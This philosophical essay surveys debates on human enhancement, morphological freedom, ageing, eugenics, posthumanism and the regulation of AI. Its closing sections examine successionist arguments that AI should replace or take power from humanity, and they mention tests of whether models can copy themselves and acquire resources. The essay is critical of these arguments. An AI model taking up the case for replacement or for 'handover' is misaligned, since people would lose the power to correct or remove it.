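The distinction between treatment and enhancement can still matter even if it is blurred. A health service that can afford only one treatment has good reason to give it to whoever is worse off, usually the ill person. The growth hormone case shows only that calling something an enhancement does not settle whether it is wrong. *Enhancement and human nature* (2009), an article about Sandel in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, also argues that "enhancement" covers so many interventions that no general case for or against it is plausible. The article is directed at Sandel, but the point applies equally to transhumanists who defend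 enhancement as such.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who co-wrote the Transhumanist Declaration, made the best-known argument for morphological freedom, the transhumanist term for a right to alter one's own body. He first gave *Morphological Freedom* (Sandberg, 2013) as a talk in 2001, and in it he derives this right from more familiar ones. Sandberg argues that people have a right to live and to seek happiness, and that they can do neither unless they are free to act. That freedom is worthless if somebody else controls their bodies, so they also have a right to their own bodies. Since one person's happiness may require a bodily change, anything from dyed hair to a change of sex, the right to a body includes the right to modify it.

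Morphological freedom is a negative right. If Sandberg wants green skin, nobody may stop him, but nobody has to pay for it or approve. The right also covers only informed, consenting adults. Sandberg's later chapter, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, looks for further limits. For example, a change that destroyed a person's autonomy would destroy the basis of the right, and someone who takes no precautions may not be competent to decide. To tell a self-experimenter from someone who is harming himself, Sandberg suggests asking whether the person would still want the procedure if a doctor carried it out with complete pain relief.

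The last step of the derivation is the weakest. My right to my body gives me a very strong claim against a surgeon who wants to operate on me by force, but a much weaker claim to every operation a surgeon is willing to sell me. Sandberg has shown that anyone who restricts bodily changes must justify the restriction, which is a valuable result but does not establish a fundamental right.

Disability scholars, by contrast, argue that the right to morphological freedom is too weak. Gregor Wolbring objects that the most able people tend to set the standard of ability, and that a right to be left alone does nothing for those who fall below it. Dale Carrico argues that consent means little without trustworthy information, health care and a secure income. Sandberg thinks this is the old dispute between liberals and social democrats about what society owes people, not one about morphological freedom.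 He may be right, but the outcome would determine who could use that freedom.

Elizabeth Parrish, the head of the biotechnology company BioViva, says that ageing is a lethal hereditary disease and that she suffers from it. In 2015 she announced that she had taken an experimental gene therapy against it at a clinic outside the United States. Sandberg points out that even a good result in one person could be due to chance.

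Cancer is bad because it weakens people, hurts them and kills them. Ageing does the same, more slowly and to everybody, so the case for treating it does not depend on whether it is classed as a disease. Ageing is no less harmful for being universal. Critics seldom deny that frailty is bad. Some, including religious writers, hold that limits give a life its shape, and others fear a society in which dictators stay in power and professors keep their posts indefinitely. But these are objections to living much longer, and they would apply equally if cures for cancer and heart disease supplied the extra years. The harm ageing does is reason enough to support research into it, even if the value of living for several centuries remains an open question.

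In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush and included both Sandel and Fukuyama, worried that a life with no end in sight might lose some of its worth. It also asked whether people had already lengthened life too much, but said it would not want to shorten the average life even if it could.

### The reversal test

Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord think a pair of judgements like the council's needs an explanation. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. They cite a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable service and the other with cheaper service that failed more often. About 60% of each group preferred the price and reliability they already had, and only about 6% preferred the other group's.

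Their main example is intelligence. They suppose that scientists have found a safe and affordable way to raise it, and proceed as follows.

1. Someone judges that raising intelligence would make the world worse overall, perhaps because cleverer people would be more easily bored or would invent deadlier weapons.
2. We ask whether lowering intelligence would make the world better. Almost everyone answers that it would not.
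3. This person now believes that human intelligence is at a local optimum, a level from which a small move in either direction makes things worse.
4. Few of the possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if we happened to be at one. The person therefore owes us a reason for thinking so. If they have none, we should suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord consider possible reasons against raising human intelligence. Evolution may have found the best level, but it selected for reproduction on the savannah, not for happiness in a society where people must read and calculate. Large brains also needed more food when food was scarce and made childbirth dangerous, but farming and caesareans have eased both problems. The transition would be a burden, since schools would need new curricula, but it would happen only once and the benefits would last. An ethics that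 counts only people who will exist anyway gives no direct reason to create cleverer children, though those children could still invent cures for everyone else.

The remaining reason is risk, and they answer that unknown dangers come with unknown benefits. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen music, poetry or science. The example is good, but a bioconservative could use it too, because *Australopithecus* is extinct.

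Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to deal with costs and risks together. In their example, a poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and everyone takes a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to cancel the damage. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and if people do nothing they will become cleverer than they ever were. Surely they should not add more poison to prevent this. But leaving the water alone has the same result as taking the therapy without any poison. Anyone who would leave the water alone therefore has a reason to favour enhancement even without the poison, and has already taken the costs and risks into account.

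The test shifts the burden of proof, but a defender of the status quo can sometimes meet it. Bostrom and Ord are content to leave human height as it is, because if everyone grew four inches taller, people would have to replace clothes, cars and doorways for no obvious benefit. An egalitarian could also object, without any bias, to making an average person either more or less clever, because either change would make society less equal.

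The test also covers only consequences, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. Someone who thinks parents have no right to choose a child's genes can accept every step and still object. This makes the poison example less decisive than it looks, because poisoning a reservoir seems wrong whatever the consequences, and it is hard to know how much of our reluctance depends on them.

A footnote contains the more damaging concession that the reversal test is less conclusive for larger changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. The test is therefore a good argument for modest enhancement but a poor one for becoming posthuman.

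### Fukuyama on equal rights

When *Foreign Policy* magazine asked eight thinkers in 2004 to name the world's most dangerous idea, Fukuyama chose transhumanism. He notes that the equality announced in the American Declaration of Independence in 1776 left out women and black people, and that it took long struggles to establish that being human entitles a person to equal rights. Fukuyama thinks this achievement rests on a belief in a shared human essence that outweighs differences of colour, beauty and intelligence. Transhumanists want to modify that essence, so he asks what rights people who make themselves superior will claim over those left behind.

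Bostrom replied the same year by separating three assumptions: that there is a unique human essence, that only those who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would remove it. He doubts that such an essence exists because the human gene pool is always changing. He adds that we would not deny moral standing to a visitor from space who was conscious and could act morally. If "essence" just means the capacity to act morally, it may well be the basis of rights, but a better memory would not take it away. Liberal democracies have only ever claimed that people are equal under the law, not that they have equal abilities.

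Bostrom shows convincingly that enhanced people would keep their rights, but he is less convincing on whether they might be entitled to more than the rest of us. Robert Sparrow observes in *The perils of post persons* that many philosophers base moral status on a being's interests, and that on this view a telepath who lived for hundreds of centuries could count for more than we do. Bostrom could answer that all moral agents count equally, however clever they are. But he also relies on the idea that animals matter to some degree, so he would have to explain why moral status can be lower than ours but not higher. Even if he could, enhanced people might not be persuaded, and Fukuyama worries partly about what powerful people would do.

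Fukuyama also makes an argument that Bostrom does not address in his reply. He thinks our good traits are bound up with our bad ones, so that people without aggression could not defend themselves and people without jealousy could not love. He infers that changing one trait would change others in ways nobody can predict. Sandberg concedes part of this when he writes that improving on evolution's design is hard and often involves trade-offs. The argument is a good reason to test each enhancement carefully for side effects, especially any that alters emotions, but a weak reason to refuse one that passes.

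### Habermas on the authorship of a life

In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in English in 2003, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas is concerned about parents designing their children. He accepts that all parents shape their children, but a daughter whose parents pushed her towards music can argue with them, give up the piano and come to see her upbringing differently. She cannot respond in the same way if they chose her genes with a musical career in mind, because their intention shaped her body before she could object. Habermas fears that she could no longer see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of the people who designed her. He makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can presume that the child would agree.

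Sandel shares Habermas's dislike of genetic design but gives two of the best replies to his argument that it limits a child's freedom. The first is that no child chooses her own genes, so the alternative to design is the genetic lottery rather than freedom. The second is that the argument doesn't cover adults who enhance themselves. Habermas can answer the first reply, because a child's genes reflect her parents' plans for her only if they chose them.

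Parents already influence what their children will be like through their choice of partner, the timing of pregnancy, diet and embryo screening. Bostrom and Ord apply their test to this parental control by asking whether less influence would be good if more would be bad. Other defenders of enhancement add that a better memory or a stronger immune system would help a child in almost any life she chose. That argument works for general abilities but fails for a child whose parents designed her to be a violinist. Habermas has therefore identified a reason to treat the two cases differently. However, part of his argument is a prediction about how designed people would feel, which is untested because nobody has yet grown up with a genome designed to make them more talented.

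### Sandel on giftedness and solidarity

Sandel objects to enhancement because he sees in it a "drive to mastery", the wish to remake nature, including our own, to suit our purposes. He thinks people who give in to this drive forget that their talents are partly a gift. He rejects most of the usual objections to enhancement. Athletes have always differed in their genes, so he doesn't think fairness can be the problem, and he thinks governments could deal with unequal access through subsidies.

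Sandel finds his clearest example in parenthood. We choose our friends partly for their qualities, but we take our children as they come, and this teaches us what the theologian William F. May calls "openness to the unbidden". May distinguishes a love that accepts the child from a love that tries to improve the child, and thinks parents need both. Sandel believes ambitious parents already have too much of the improving kind. He does not object to medicine, because he thinks it lets a child's natural capacities flourish.

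He names three things at risk, which Christianity Today's *Content & Context* (2004) lists as humility, a bearable amount of responsibility, and solidarity. His argument about solidarity is the most political. People pool the cost of illness partly because nobody knows who will fall ill. If people could choose their genes, the successful might decide they owed nothing to luck and see the less able as people whose parents had failed to fix them.

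Bostrom and Ord admit that their test may clear Sandel of status quo bias, because he seems to want parents to have less influence than they have now. The legal scholar John Danaher agrees that solidarity is valuable, but thinks that critics can overestimate it and that they neglect ways of managing enhancement to protect it. Tax-funded health services offer some support for his view, since they pay to treat people whose inherited illnesses were entirely predictable. As for mastery, a person can be grateful for a talent and still want to improve it, as musicians who practise often do.

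### Agar on what humans have reason to want

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar is an unusual critic of transhumanism because he defended a good deal of genetic choice in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004). In *Humanity's End* (2010) he opposes only radical enhancement, which would take human abilities far beyond anything now possible. He bases his case on what he calls species-relativism, the view that members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of life that members of another have no reason to want. Dogs have a far better sense of smell than we do, but that gives us no reason to adopt a dog's values. In the same way, posthumans might love their lives without giving us any reason to want to become posthuman. If we did become posthuman, we might lose interest in the people and projects that matter to us now.

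Bostrom had answered an earlier version of this argument in an exchange that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies reproduced in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*. He grants that posthumans could be wrong about what is valuable. But he argues that what is good for us may depend on what we would want if we fully understood it, and that we may not be able to fully understand some things until we are posthuman. He and Ord also compare enhancement to growing up, which changes a child profoundly without being bad for her.

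Comparing becoming posthuman to growing up is less helpful than it seems, because a child grows into a kind of life her parents already know, while nobody can report back from a posthuman one. Agar doesn't have to show that we have a duty to stay human, only that we lack a good reason to stop being human. This answers the critics who say he argues in a circle because being human is not in itself a reason to stay human. Bostrom's reply raises a possibility but doesn't give us a good reason to become posthuman.

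Most people may want only limited enhancement. Sandberg cites a survey in which between 35% and 54% of students were willing to enhance abilities such as reflexes, memory for facts and mathematics. Only 13% would enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness, because the students saw these traits as part of who they were.

### The eugenics charge

Critics often say that transhumanism is eugenics under a new name. In *Future Monsters (Revolution of the Crabs)*, Greene (2026) gives it "eugenicist origins in the 1950s". Julian Huxley's record supports Greene. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, soon after publishing his essay on transhumanism. In a 1936 lecture to the society, he argued that nobody could compare people's heredity fairly until their living conditions were more equal, but also that long unemployment should be a ground for sterilisation while society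 stayed as it was. As head of UNESCO in 1946, he accepted that a radical eugenic policy was politically impossible, but hoped that public discussion would help the "unthinkable" become thinkable. He also co-wrote a book against Nazi racial science, and by 1962 his main proposal was voluntary insemination with sperm from selected donors.

The charge rests not only on Huxley but also on a 1996 message to the Extropians' email list, in which Bostrom wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023 and said that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term. These facts are good reasons to examine transhumanist proposals closely, but they cannot show whether the proposals are wrong, and most later transhumanists took little from Huxley.

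Transhumanists answer that the great crime of eugenics was state coercion. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000. Sandberg presents morphological freedom as a protection against such coercion, because a right to change one's body includes a right not to. He argues that governments and large organisations have committed the worst abuses of biomedicine, and that the damage from individuals' mistakes stays small. Agar keeps the word in his phrase "liberal eugenics", but he leaves the choice to parents, with no official plan for the population.

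Many small private choices can add up to a large problem. In India, enough couples aborted female foetuses to distort the country's sex ratio, even though nobody ordered them to have sons and the government banned prenatal sex tests in the 1990s. Markets can also put pressure on parents. If some parents buy their children extra height, average children become relatively short, and their parents feel they must buy it as well. In the end everybody has paid for height that gives nobody an advantage. Fukuyama asks more generally whether anyone could hold back once some people had moved ahead.

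Sandberg sees part of this problem. He imagines a health official who is not allowed to force disabled people to accept a cure, and who instead calls those who refuse it irresponsible and a waste of public money. A ban on compulsion would not help them, so he also wants laws against discrimination and a culture that tolerates different bodies. James Hughes (2002) is less cautious. In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, he predicts that the freedom to change one's weight, sex or racial characteristics will reduce oppression to a matter of aesthetic prejudice. But a woman who lightened her skin to get a job would be choosing freely while also giving in to racism.

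A transhumanist can fairly reply that social pressure also makes parents teach their children to read. So it matters whether a trait is good for the child or only protects her from other people's prejudice. Literacy is plainly good for her, while lighter skin would only protect her from prejudice. State coercion does differ from parental choice, and forced sterilisation is far worse than an embryo test. But that difference answers only half the charge, because the other half depends on how hard it is for a family to refuse. Governments can make refusing easier by supporting disabled people and outlawing discrimination.

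### What a government could act on

A liberal government usually restricts a choice only if it harms other people, affects someone who cannot consent, or damages shared institutions, even when there is a good argument that the choice is unwise. Habermas's argument meets this standard for embryos but does not apply to adults. Fukuyama's concern for equal rights, Sandel's concern for solidarity, and the worry about competition over height all meet it, though each depends on predictions that could be wrong.

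Sandel's objection to mastery cannot serve as a basis for regulation because it depends on parents' motives. Two couples might order the same embryo test, one out of vanity and the other after watching a relative die, and no regulator could tell them apart. A parent can still read Sandel and decide against the test. Part of Agar's argument is also a matter for individuals, since it concerns what people have reason to want for themselves. But he also thinks that radically enhanced people would threaten everyone else's freedom, and governments would have to take that seriously.

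For transhumanists, morphological freedom is an argument against banning enhancement and for protecting people who refuse it. Because it is a negative right, it does not entitle anyone to public money. The transhumanist argument about ageing, however, is a reason to publicly fund research into ageing alongside research into particular diseases.

### Democratic transhumanism

Hughes goes much further and wants the state to fund enhancement. In his 2002 essay he argues that biotechnology has created a new political division, between transhumanists and those he calls "bio-Luddites", that cuts across left and right. Until then most transhumanists had been libertarians, who had little to say about equality. Under his democratic transhumanism, companies would have to prove that enhancements are safe, and national health insurance would cover them. Parents would have access to genetic technologies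 that could make their children as capable as other children. He also wants a guaranteed income for people who lose their work to automation.

He spends much of the essay trying to win over libertarians. He points out that no insurance policy could cover the accidental destruction of the biosphere, so governments have to prevent catastrophes. Voters will ban a technology they do not trust, so regulation helps enhancement by building public trust. Enhanced people would at first be a small minority and would badly need the state's protection. He also finds it odd that people who want to replace nature with design admire the market for being natural and undesigned.

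Sandberg worries less about inequality. He expects prices to fall so quickly that new technologies reach the poor in much less than a generation. Mobile phones fit this pattern, but gene therapies so far do not, and several have gone on sale at more than $2 million per patient. Hughes's worry looks better founded, at least for such treatments.

If a health service paid for enhancement, as Hughes proposes, it would have to decide which changes count as improvements, and it would have a financial interest in people accepting them. This would put it in the position of Sandberg's official. Hughes relies on democratic control to prevent abuse, but elected legislatures passed the sterilisation laws in the American states and in Sweden. A democratic enhancement programme would therefore need something like Sandberg's right as a limit on what majorities could do.

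### Hughes turns Agar's argument against machines

In *Humanity's End*, Agar singled out four transhumanists: Hughes, Bostrom, Kurzweil and the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey. In October 2026, after fifteen years of disagreement, Hughes conceded a large part of Agar's argument in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes 2026). He thinks Agar described a real danger but attributed it to the wrong beings. The argument is that nothing obliges us to create minds that would replace or rule us, and that even a kind ruler we could not understand would still be a ruler. Hughes considers this a weak objection to enhancing people but a strong one to building superintelligence or welcoming it as humanity's successor.

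He gives two reasons for the difference. First, enhancement is gradual and continuous with existing aids such as eyeglasses and cochlear implants. A woman who receives a neural prosthesis for dementia, and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing, is still somebody's daughter and still votes, pays taxes and grieves. Second, enhanced people arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate, whereas superintelligent machines, he argues, are arriving all at once, and even their makers do not understand them.

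Hughes therefore proposes a "conservative immigration policy for machines". Democratic states would decide whether AI with a will of its own may emerge. If it did, they would judge its values and behaviour cautiously and extend its legal status, possibly to personhood, only as it earned trust. He admits the irony, since he favours very open borders for people.

Hughes also thinks Agar got the timing wrong. He writes that the hostile posthumans already exist and are billionaires, whose money gives them superhuman powers of surveillance and political influence. This is partly a joke, but it fits his older view in *Beyond the human race and human racism*, where he expected the real division to be between people who want wide access to enabling technologies and the corporations and governments that deny it.

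Hughes's reply to Agar is strongest where the two disagree least. Agar objects to radical enhancement, not to pacemakers or treatments for dementia, but a long series of small enhancements can add up to a radical one. Hughes cannot rule this out by appealing to the boundary of the human species, because he regards that boundary as arbitrary. His own standard for membership of the moral community is that beings can live together in rough equality, under moral codes that each can understand. He accepts that a machine might one day meet this standard, but a person's descendants might not meet it after three hundred years of enhancing themselves.

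## Posthumanism, and whether machines should succeed human beings

Agar and Hughes disagree about which beings could live with us as equals, but both assume that there is an "us" to join, which critical posthumanists doubt. As Herbrechter stresses in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, critical posthumanists want to leave behind the humanist picture of a separate, sovereign human, not human beings themselves.

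### What Haraway, Hayles and Braidotti deny

Haraway (1991), in *A Cyborg Manifesto*, denied that firm lines still separated humans from animals, organisms from machines, or the physical from the non-physical. Tool use and language no longer clearly set people apart from apes, machines had begun to seem lively, and electronics had become too small to see at work. Her cyborg, a hybrid of organism and machine, stands for all of us. Haraway, a socialist feminist, thought a world of cyborgs could mean "the final imposition of a grid of control on the planet" or people who no longer fear their kinship with animals and machines, and she wanted her readers to keep both possibilities in view. She also saw the cyborg as the end point of Western individualism, a self that depends on nothing and nobody, "a man in space". Critical posthumanists see the transhumanist in roughly this way.

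N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who also trained as a chemist, denies that a mind is a pattern of information that could leave its body. Her *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) traces how this view arose. In the 1950 Turing test, the judge never sees who or what is answering, so intelligence becomes a matter of handling symbols and the body is irrelevant. Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener defined information separately from whatever carries it. Nearly four decades after the Turing test, the roboticist Hans Moravec concluded that a person is essentially such a pattern, and that a computer could hold it as well as a brain. Hayles thinks Shannon's definition suited certain technical purposes but cannot support a theory of consciousness.

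In a reply published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Russell Blackford objects that Hayles never proved her case, although he largely shares her doubts about uploading. He has a point, because a history of how an idea arose doesn't show that the idea is false. A defender of uploading needs only the claim that the right organisation of processes makes a mind, whatever it runs on, and that claim doesn't depend on Shannon's information theory. Hayles may still be right that thinking depends on the kind of body the thinker has, in which case an upload would at least think differently from the person it came from.

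The philosopher Rosi Braidotti argues that "human" has never been a neutral word. *The Posthuman* (Braidotti, 2013) begins by remarking that not all of us can say with certainty "that we have always been human". In her Yale lectures, *Posthuman, All Too Human*, Braidotti (2017) calls it a term that gives access to rights and privileges. Olympe de Gouges wrote a declaration of the rights of woman in 1791 because the French Revolution's principles had done nothing for women, and she died under the guillotine. Toussaint L'Ouverture tried to apply the same principles to the enslaved people of Haiti, and the French suppressed his efforts by force.

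Braidotti separates this criticism from hatred of people. She contrasts philosophical anti-humanism with the attitude of a Finnish teenager who shot eight people dead at his school in 2007, after posting a video of himself in a T-shirt that read "Humanity is overrated".

Critics have called transhumanism "humanism on steroids". Braidotti and Jones (2022), in *Critical Posthuman Theory*, use the philosopher Francesca Ferrando's word for it, "ultra-humanism", and add that it threatens to create two tiers of humanity, those who have the technology and those who don't. According to the review *A More Persistent Posthumanism*, the literary scholar Cary Wolfe finds evidence for the charge in Bostrom's own history of the movement, which traces transhumanism to Renaissance ideas of human perfectibility.

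In *H-*, a Metanexus essay whose title reverses the transhumanist symbol H+, Hayles accepts the transhumanists' view that people and their tools have always evolved together. But she objects that they write about the individual who escapes death and hardly at all about population growth, scarce resources, or how the young would support the old. This criticism fits the Extropians better than it fits Hughes, who wants national health insurance to pay for enhancement.

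*Transhumanism, Tragic Humanism, and The View From Nowhere* (2017), a post on CASTAC's blog about the anthropology of technology, argues against calling transhumanism a form of humanism, on the grounds that its followers are anxious about extinction and enthusiastic about non-human flourishing. Each side seems right about different people, since someone who wants a longer life and a better memory has kept the humanist ideal, while someone who would be content for machines to succeed human beings has given it up.

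### Regulating relations instead of individuals

Much AI regulation is human-centred by design. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists "human-centric" AI among its aims. It bans systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made, and it requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems and stop them. Such rules assume that people are already complete, with wills of their own, before they encounter a machine that then serves or threatens them.

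Hayles thinks that picture misleads policy-makers. She told Damiani (2025), in *When We Became Posthuman*, that it is "a disastrous mistake" to suppose that only humans exercise agency in cognitive assemblages, her term for groups of people, other organisms and machines that process information together.

Suppose a hospital buys software that warns nurses of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A human-centred regulator checks that the software is accurate and that a nurse can overrule it. A posthumanist regulator would test the nurses and the software together, on the ward and at normal staffing levels. A nurse with twelve patients and an alarm every few minutes will end up obeying the software or ignoring it, and either way she isn't overseeing it. The regulator would also look beyond the hospital, to the people who labelled the training data and to the power and water that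 the data centre uses. Braidotti takes this approach to high-tech farming when she shows greenhouses that resemble moon stations and points out that unregistered migrants pick most of the produce.

The same approach changes the questions about the lawyer's brain implant in the first section. Lockhart (2025), in *Transhumanism as Capitalist Continuity*, suggests that an enhanced person should ask "Whose human am I?", and whether the answer is Apple, Meta or Google. This concern has some precedent. In 2022 journalists reported that the American company Second Sight had stopped supporting its retinal implants, which left hundreds of blind people with ageing devices in their eyes and nobody obliged to repair them. Those patients had consented to surgery, but they had no power over the company afterwards, and a regulator who looked only at consent would have missed that.

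The posthumanist approach differs from existing law in degree. The AI Act already requires providers to guard against people's tendency to rely too much on a machine, and it requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy use. Posthumanists offer the least help in deciding when to stop tracing connections, since everything connects to something else and a regulator with a limited budget has to leave most of it out. Their approach also doesn't help the regulator decide how much river water a more accurate alarm is worth. Lockhart recommends participatory governance, which involves more people in the decision but doesn't settle what they should decide.

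### Whether accountability needs the individual

If a bank's software wrongly refuses a woman a loan, she needs to count as someone who can bring a claim, and she needs someone to bring it against. If agency is spread across programmers, data, machines and customers, the bank's lawyers could use that to argue that the bank isn't responsible. Hayles also doubts whether a person inside such an assemblage has free will at all, which gives the lawyers another argument.

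Braidotti's own examples strengthen this objection. De Gouges and Toussaint L'Ouverture demanded to be included among rights-bearing individuals, not to abolish the category, and their demand had force because the revolutionaries had claimed to speak for everyone. People who have never been denied personhood can more easily find it limiting. Braidotti and Jones report a related worry from the scholar Zakiyyah Jackson, who warns that calls to move "beyond the human" can reinforce racism when they ignore what Black and decolonial thinkers have said about humanism.

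When pressed, however, the leading posthumanists don't abandon the idea of the individual. Herbrechter rejects individualism but keeps individuality. Hayles wants to keep what was valuable in liberal humanism, and says that a labourer working for wages was better off than a serf. As an example of individual action, she gives Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train. The bacteria in her body die with her, so we have to say that she decided as an individual. Hayles concludes that we sometimes act as individuals and sometimes as collectives of organisms.

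A death in Arizona shows how the two views can work together, and how they can fail to. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators examined the whole arrangement and found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking and managed safety poorly, the software had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona had supervised the tests loosely. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

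The investigators needed a relational view to find out why Herzberg died. But to punish or compensate anyone, the law needs persons as well as a list of contributing relations. Those persons don't have to be sovereign or free of influence. A legal person is an entity against which others can make claims, and a company can be one without having an inner self. The objection therefore refutes a posthumanism that abolishes the subject, a view few leading posthumanists hold. It doesn't refute the more moderate kind, although good accident investigators already do much of what that kind recommends.

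### Roden's speculative posthumanism

The school discussed so far criticises an idea of the human, not the human species. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) considers actual successors to the species. His speculative posthumanism holds that descendants of present-day humans could cease to be human through technical alteration. It does not imply that this would be good or bad.

Roden, a British philosopher, defines the posthuman by its independence from what he calls the Wide Human, rather than by the loss of essential human traits. The Wide Human is the network of people, domestic animals, tools, languages and institutions that sustain one another. On his account, a being becomes posthuman when technology has altered it so that it no longer belongs to this network and can function and reproduce on its own, or when it descends from such a being. Agar, whose case against radical enhancement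 rests on what members of a species have reason to value, distinguishes species by whether their members can interbreed. Roden replies that this test cannot be used to classify machines or creatures that reproduce in a laboratory.

The AI systems of 2013 came nowhere near meeting Roden's standard, because people had to build, maintain and power them. That remains true of the far more capable systems of 2026. His standard has the advantage of being partly testable. In 2025, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests that measure whether models can obtain money and computers and copy themselves.

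Roden's definition leaves open what posthumans would be like. They might be hugely intelligent, or resemble the Borg of *Star Trek*, a powerful collective whose members have lost the ability to reflect for themselves. They might think without anything like sentences. They might even have experiences without a self, in which case it is unclear whether a life could go well or badly for them.

This produces what he calls the posthuman impasse. If our technology may create such beings, we have a duty to work out whether that would be good or terrible, but they may differ from us so much that we can't evaluate them in advance.

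Roden responds that a disconnection would emerge from a long process, and that nobody can infer its character from the starting conditions, so the process has to run before anyone can know what it would be like. Once posthumans existed, we might well come to understand them, perhaps with help from beings halfway between them and us. He concludes that since we have an interest in evaluating posthumans, we have an interest in making them or becoming them.

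He expects someone to invoke the precautionary principle, the rule that serious possible harm justifies restricting a technology before the harm is proved. He answers that a version strict enough to forbid every uncertain technology would also forbid giving technologies up, since that has uncertain effects too. A more reasonable version requires some evidence of harm, but that evidence won't exist until the technology is about to produce posthumans, just as nobody who read the nineteenth-century logicians Boole and Frege could have foreseen the computer industry.

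This argument supports less than Roden wants it to. An interest in finding something out is only one interest among others, and it is weak when the experiment might kill the experimenters. He observes that once a new kind of event has happened, people can predict the next one, but this is little help if nobody survives the first. His answer on precaution also supports a more cautious policy than his own. If the warning signs appear when a technology is poised to produce posthumans, a government has a reason to let research go to that point, watch closely, and stop there. It would learn less about posthuman lives than Roden hopes, but it could still reverse its decision.

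### The case for letting machines replace us

Successionists think they already know enough to conclude that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. They argue for this in several quite different ways.

According to Metanexus, Moravec expected intelligent machines to be our evolutionary successors and thought we would embrace them as "mind children". Hayles doubts that feelings which evolved around biological babies would transfer to machines made by entirely different means. The analogy is also flawed because, although parents hope their children will outlive them, very few would agree to die early to make room for them.

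The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that machines will inevitably succeed human beings. He reasons that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that we may as well take pride in what we have made. Even if every premise is right, the conclusion doesn't follow. Death is inevitable, yet we still think it is better to die later and worse to be killed. The first premise could also become false if governments agreed to act together.

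Other successionists appeal to value or purpose. According to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), Ginevra Lily Davis proposes in her essay "The Silicon Man" that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Evolution has no purposes, so this can only be a metaphor. Teslo, a writer who had just moved to San Francisco, also overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place. This view is more serious, because if a digital mind could be happier and wiser than a human one, preferring humans merely because they are our own kind looks like prejudice.

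Nobody knows whether machines can feel anything, so replacing humans with them might end billions of conscious lives and create none. If machines can feel, their happiness is a reason to create them, but it doesn't justify getting rid of the people already here, just as a couple's hope of a happier second child wouldn't justify harming their first. A successionist has to explain why the machines couldn't flourish alongside us.

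The philosopher Émile Torres, who helped to coin the acronym TESCREAL, is a persistent critic of these ideas. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes two routes to a digital successor: uploading human minds and building separate AIs. Torres argues that an upload would be somebody else, even though uploading sounds gentler because we would seem to survive it. A computer could run two copies of the same upload, one in France and one in China, and one person can't be in both places at once. This is a good argument against presenting uploading as survival, though some philosophers answer that a sufficiently faithful copy would preserve everything worth caring about.

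It is hard to say how many people want machines to replace human beings, and Torres and Teslo both rely on anecdotes. Torres calls the version with separate AIs "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley, and cites a June 2025 San Francisco symposium called "Worthy Successor" and the technologist Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe people out. Teslo, who also listened to people in the industry, thinks the view is uncommon.

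### Replacement, disempowerment and coexistence

On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's operating system and then passes control to it. Torres (2026) collects the reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* The AI critic Gary Marcus thought Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI thought he meant that we are building a successor species.

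Musk had used the image in 2014, when he wrote that he hoped we were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence. By his own account, he also fell out with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. His tone has since changed, but he doesn't say in the post what happens to the bootloader afterwards. In a computer, it stays intact but no longer controls what the machine does.

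Three outcomes are easy to confuse. In replacement, humans die out and machines remain. In disempowerment, humans live on, perhaps in great comfort, but machines decide the direction of civilisation. In coexistence, humans share the world with machines that may have some standing of their own, and people keep the power to revise the terms. Hughes's cautious "immigration policy for machines" is a plan for coexistence. Musk's sentence could describe either replacement or disempowerment, and his critics mostly assumed replacement, the worse of the two.

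Disempowerment has more respectable supporters than replacement does. An employee of a leading AI company told Teslo that he saw no alternative to disempowerment once superintelligence arrived. He didn't prefer it, but he thought it was better than everyone dying. Others present it as a goal and call it "handover". Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. He asks why they shouldn't simply tell it "please arrange the world as you see fit".

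There is a case for handing power to a benevolent AI. Humans have governed themselves with wars, famines and much cruelty, and a ruler who really was wiser and kinder would spare many people great suffering. Most of us already leave some decisions to people who know more than we do, such as surgeons and central bankers. But we can dismiss a central banker, whereas a handover to an AI would be permanent, or would last as long as the AI wished, so people would have no power to correct a mistake about its benevolence. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that benevolence, and how the consent of most of humanity would be obtained.

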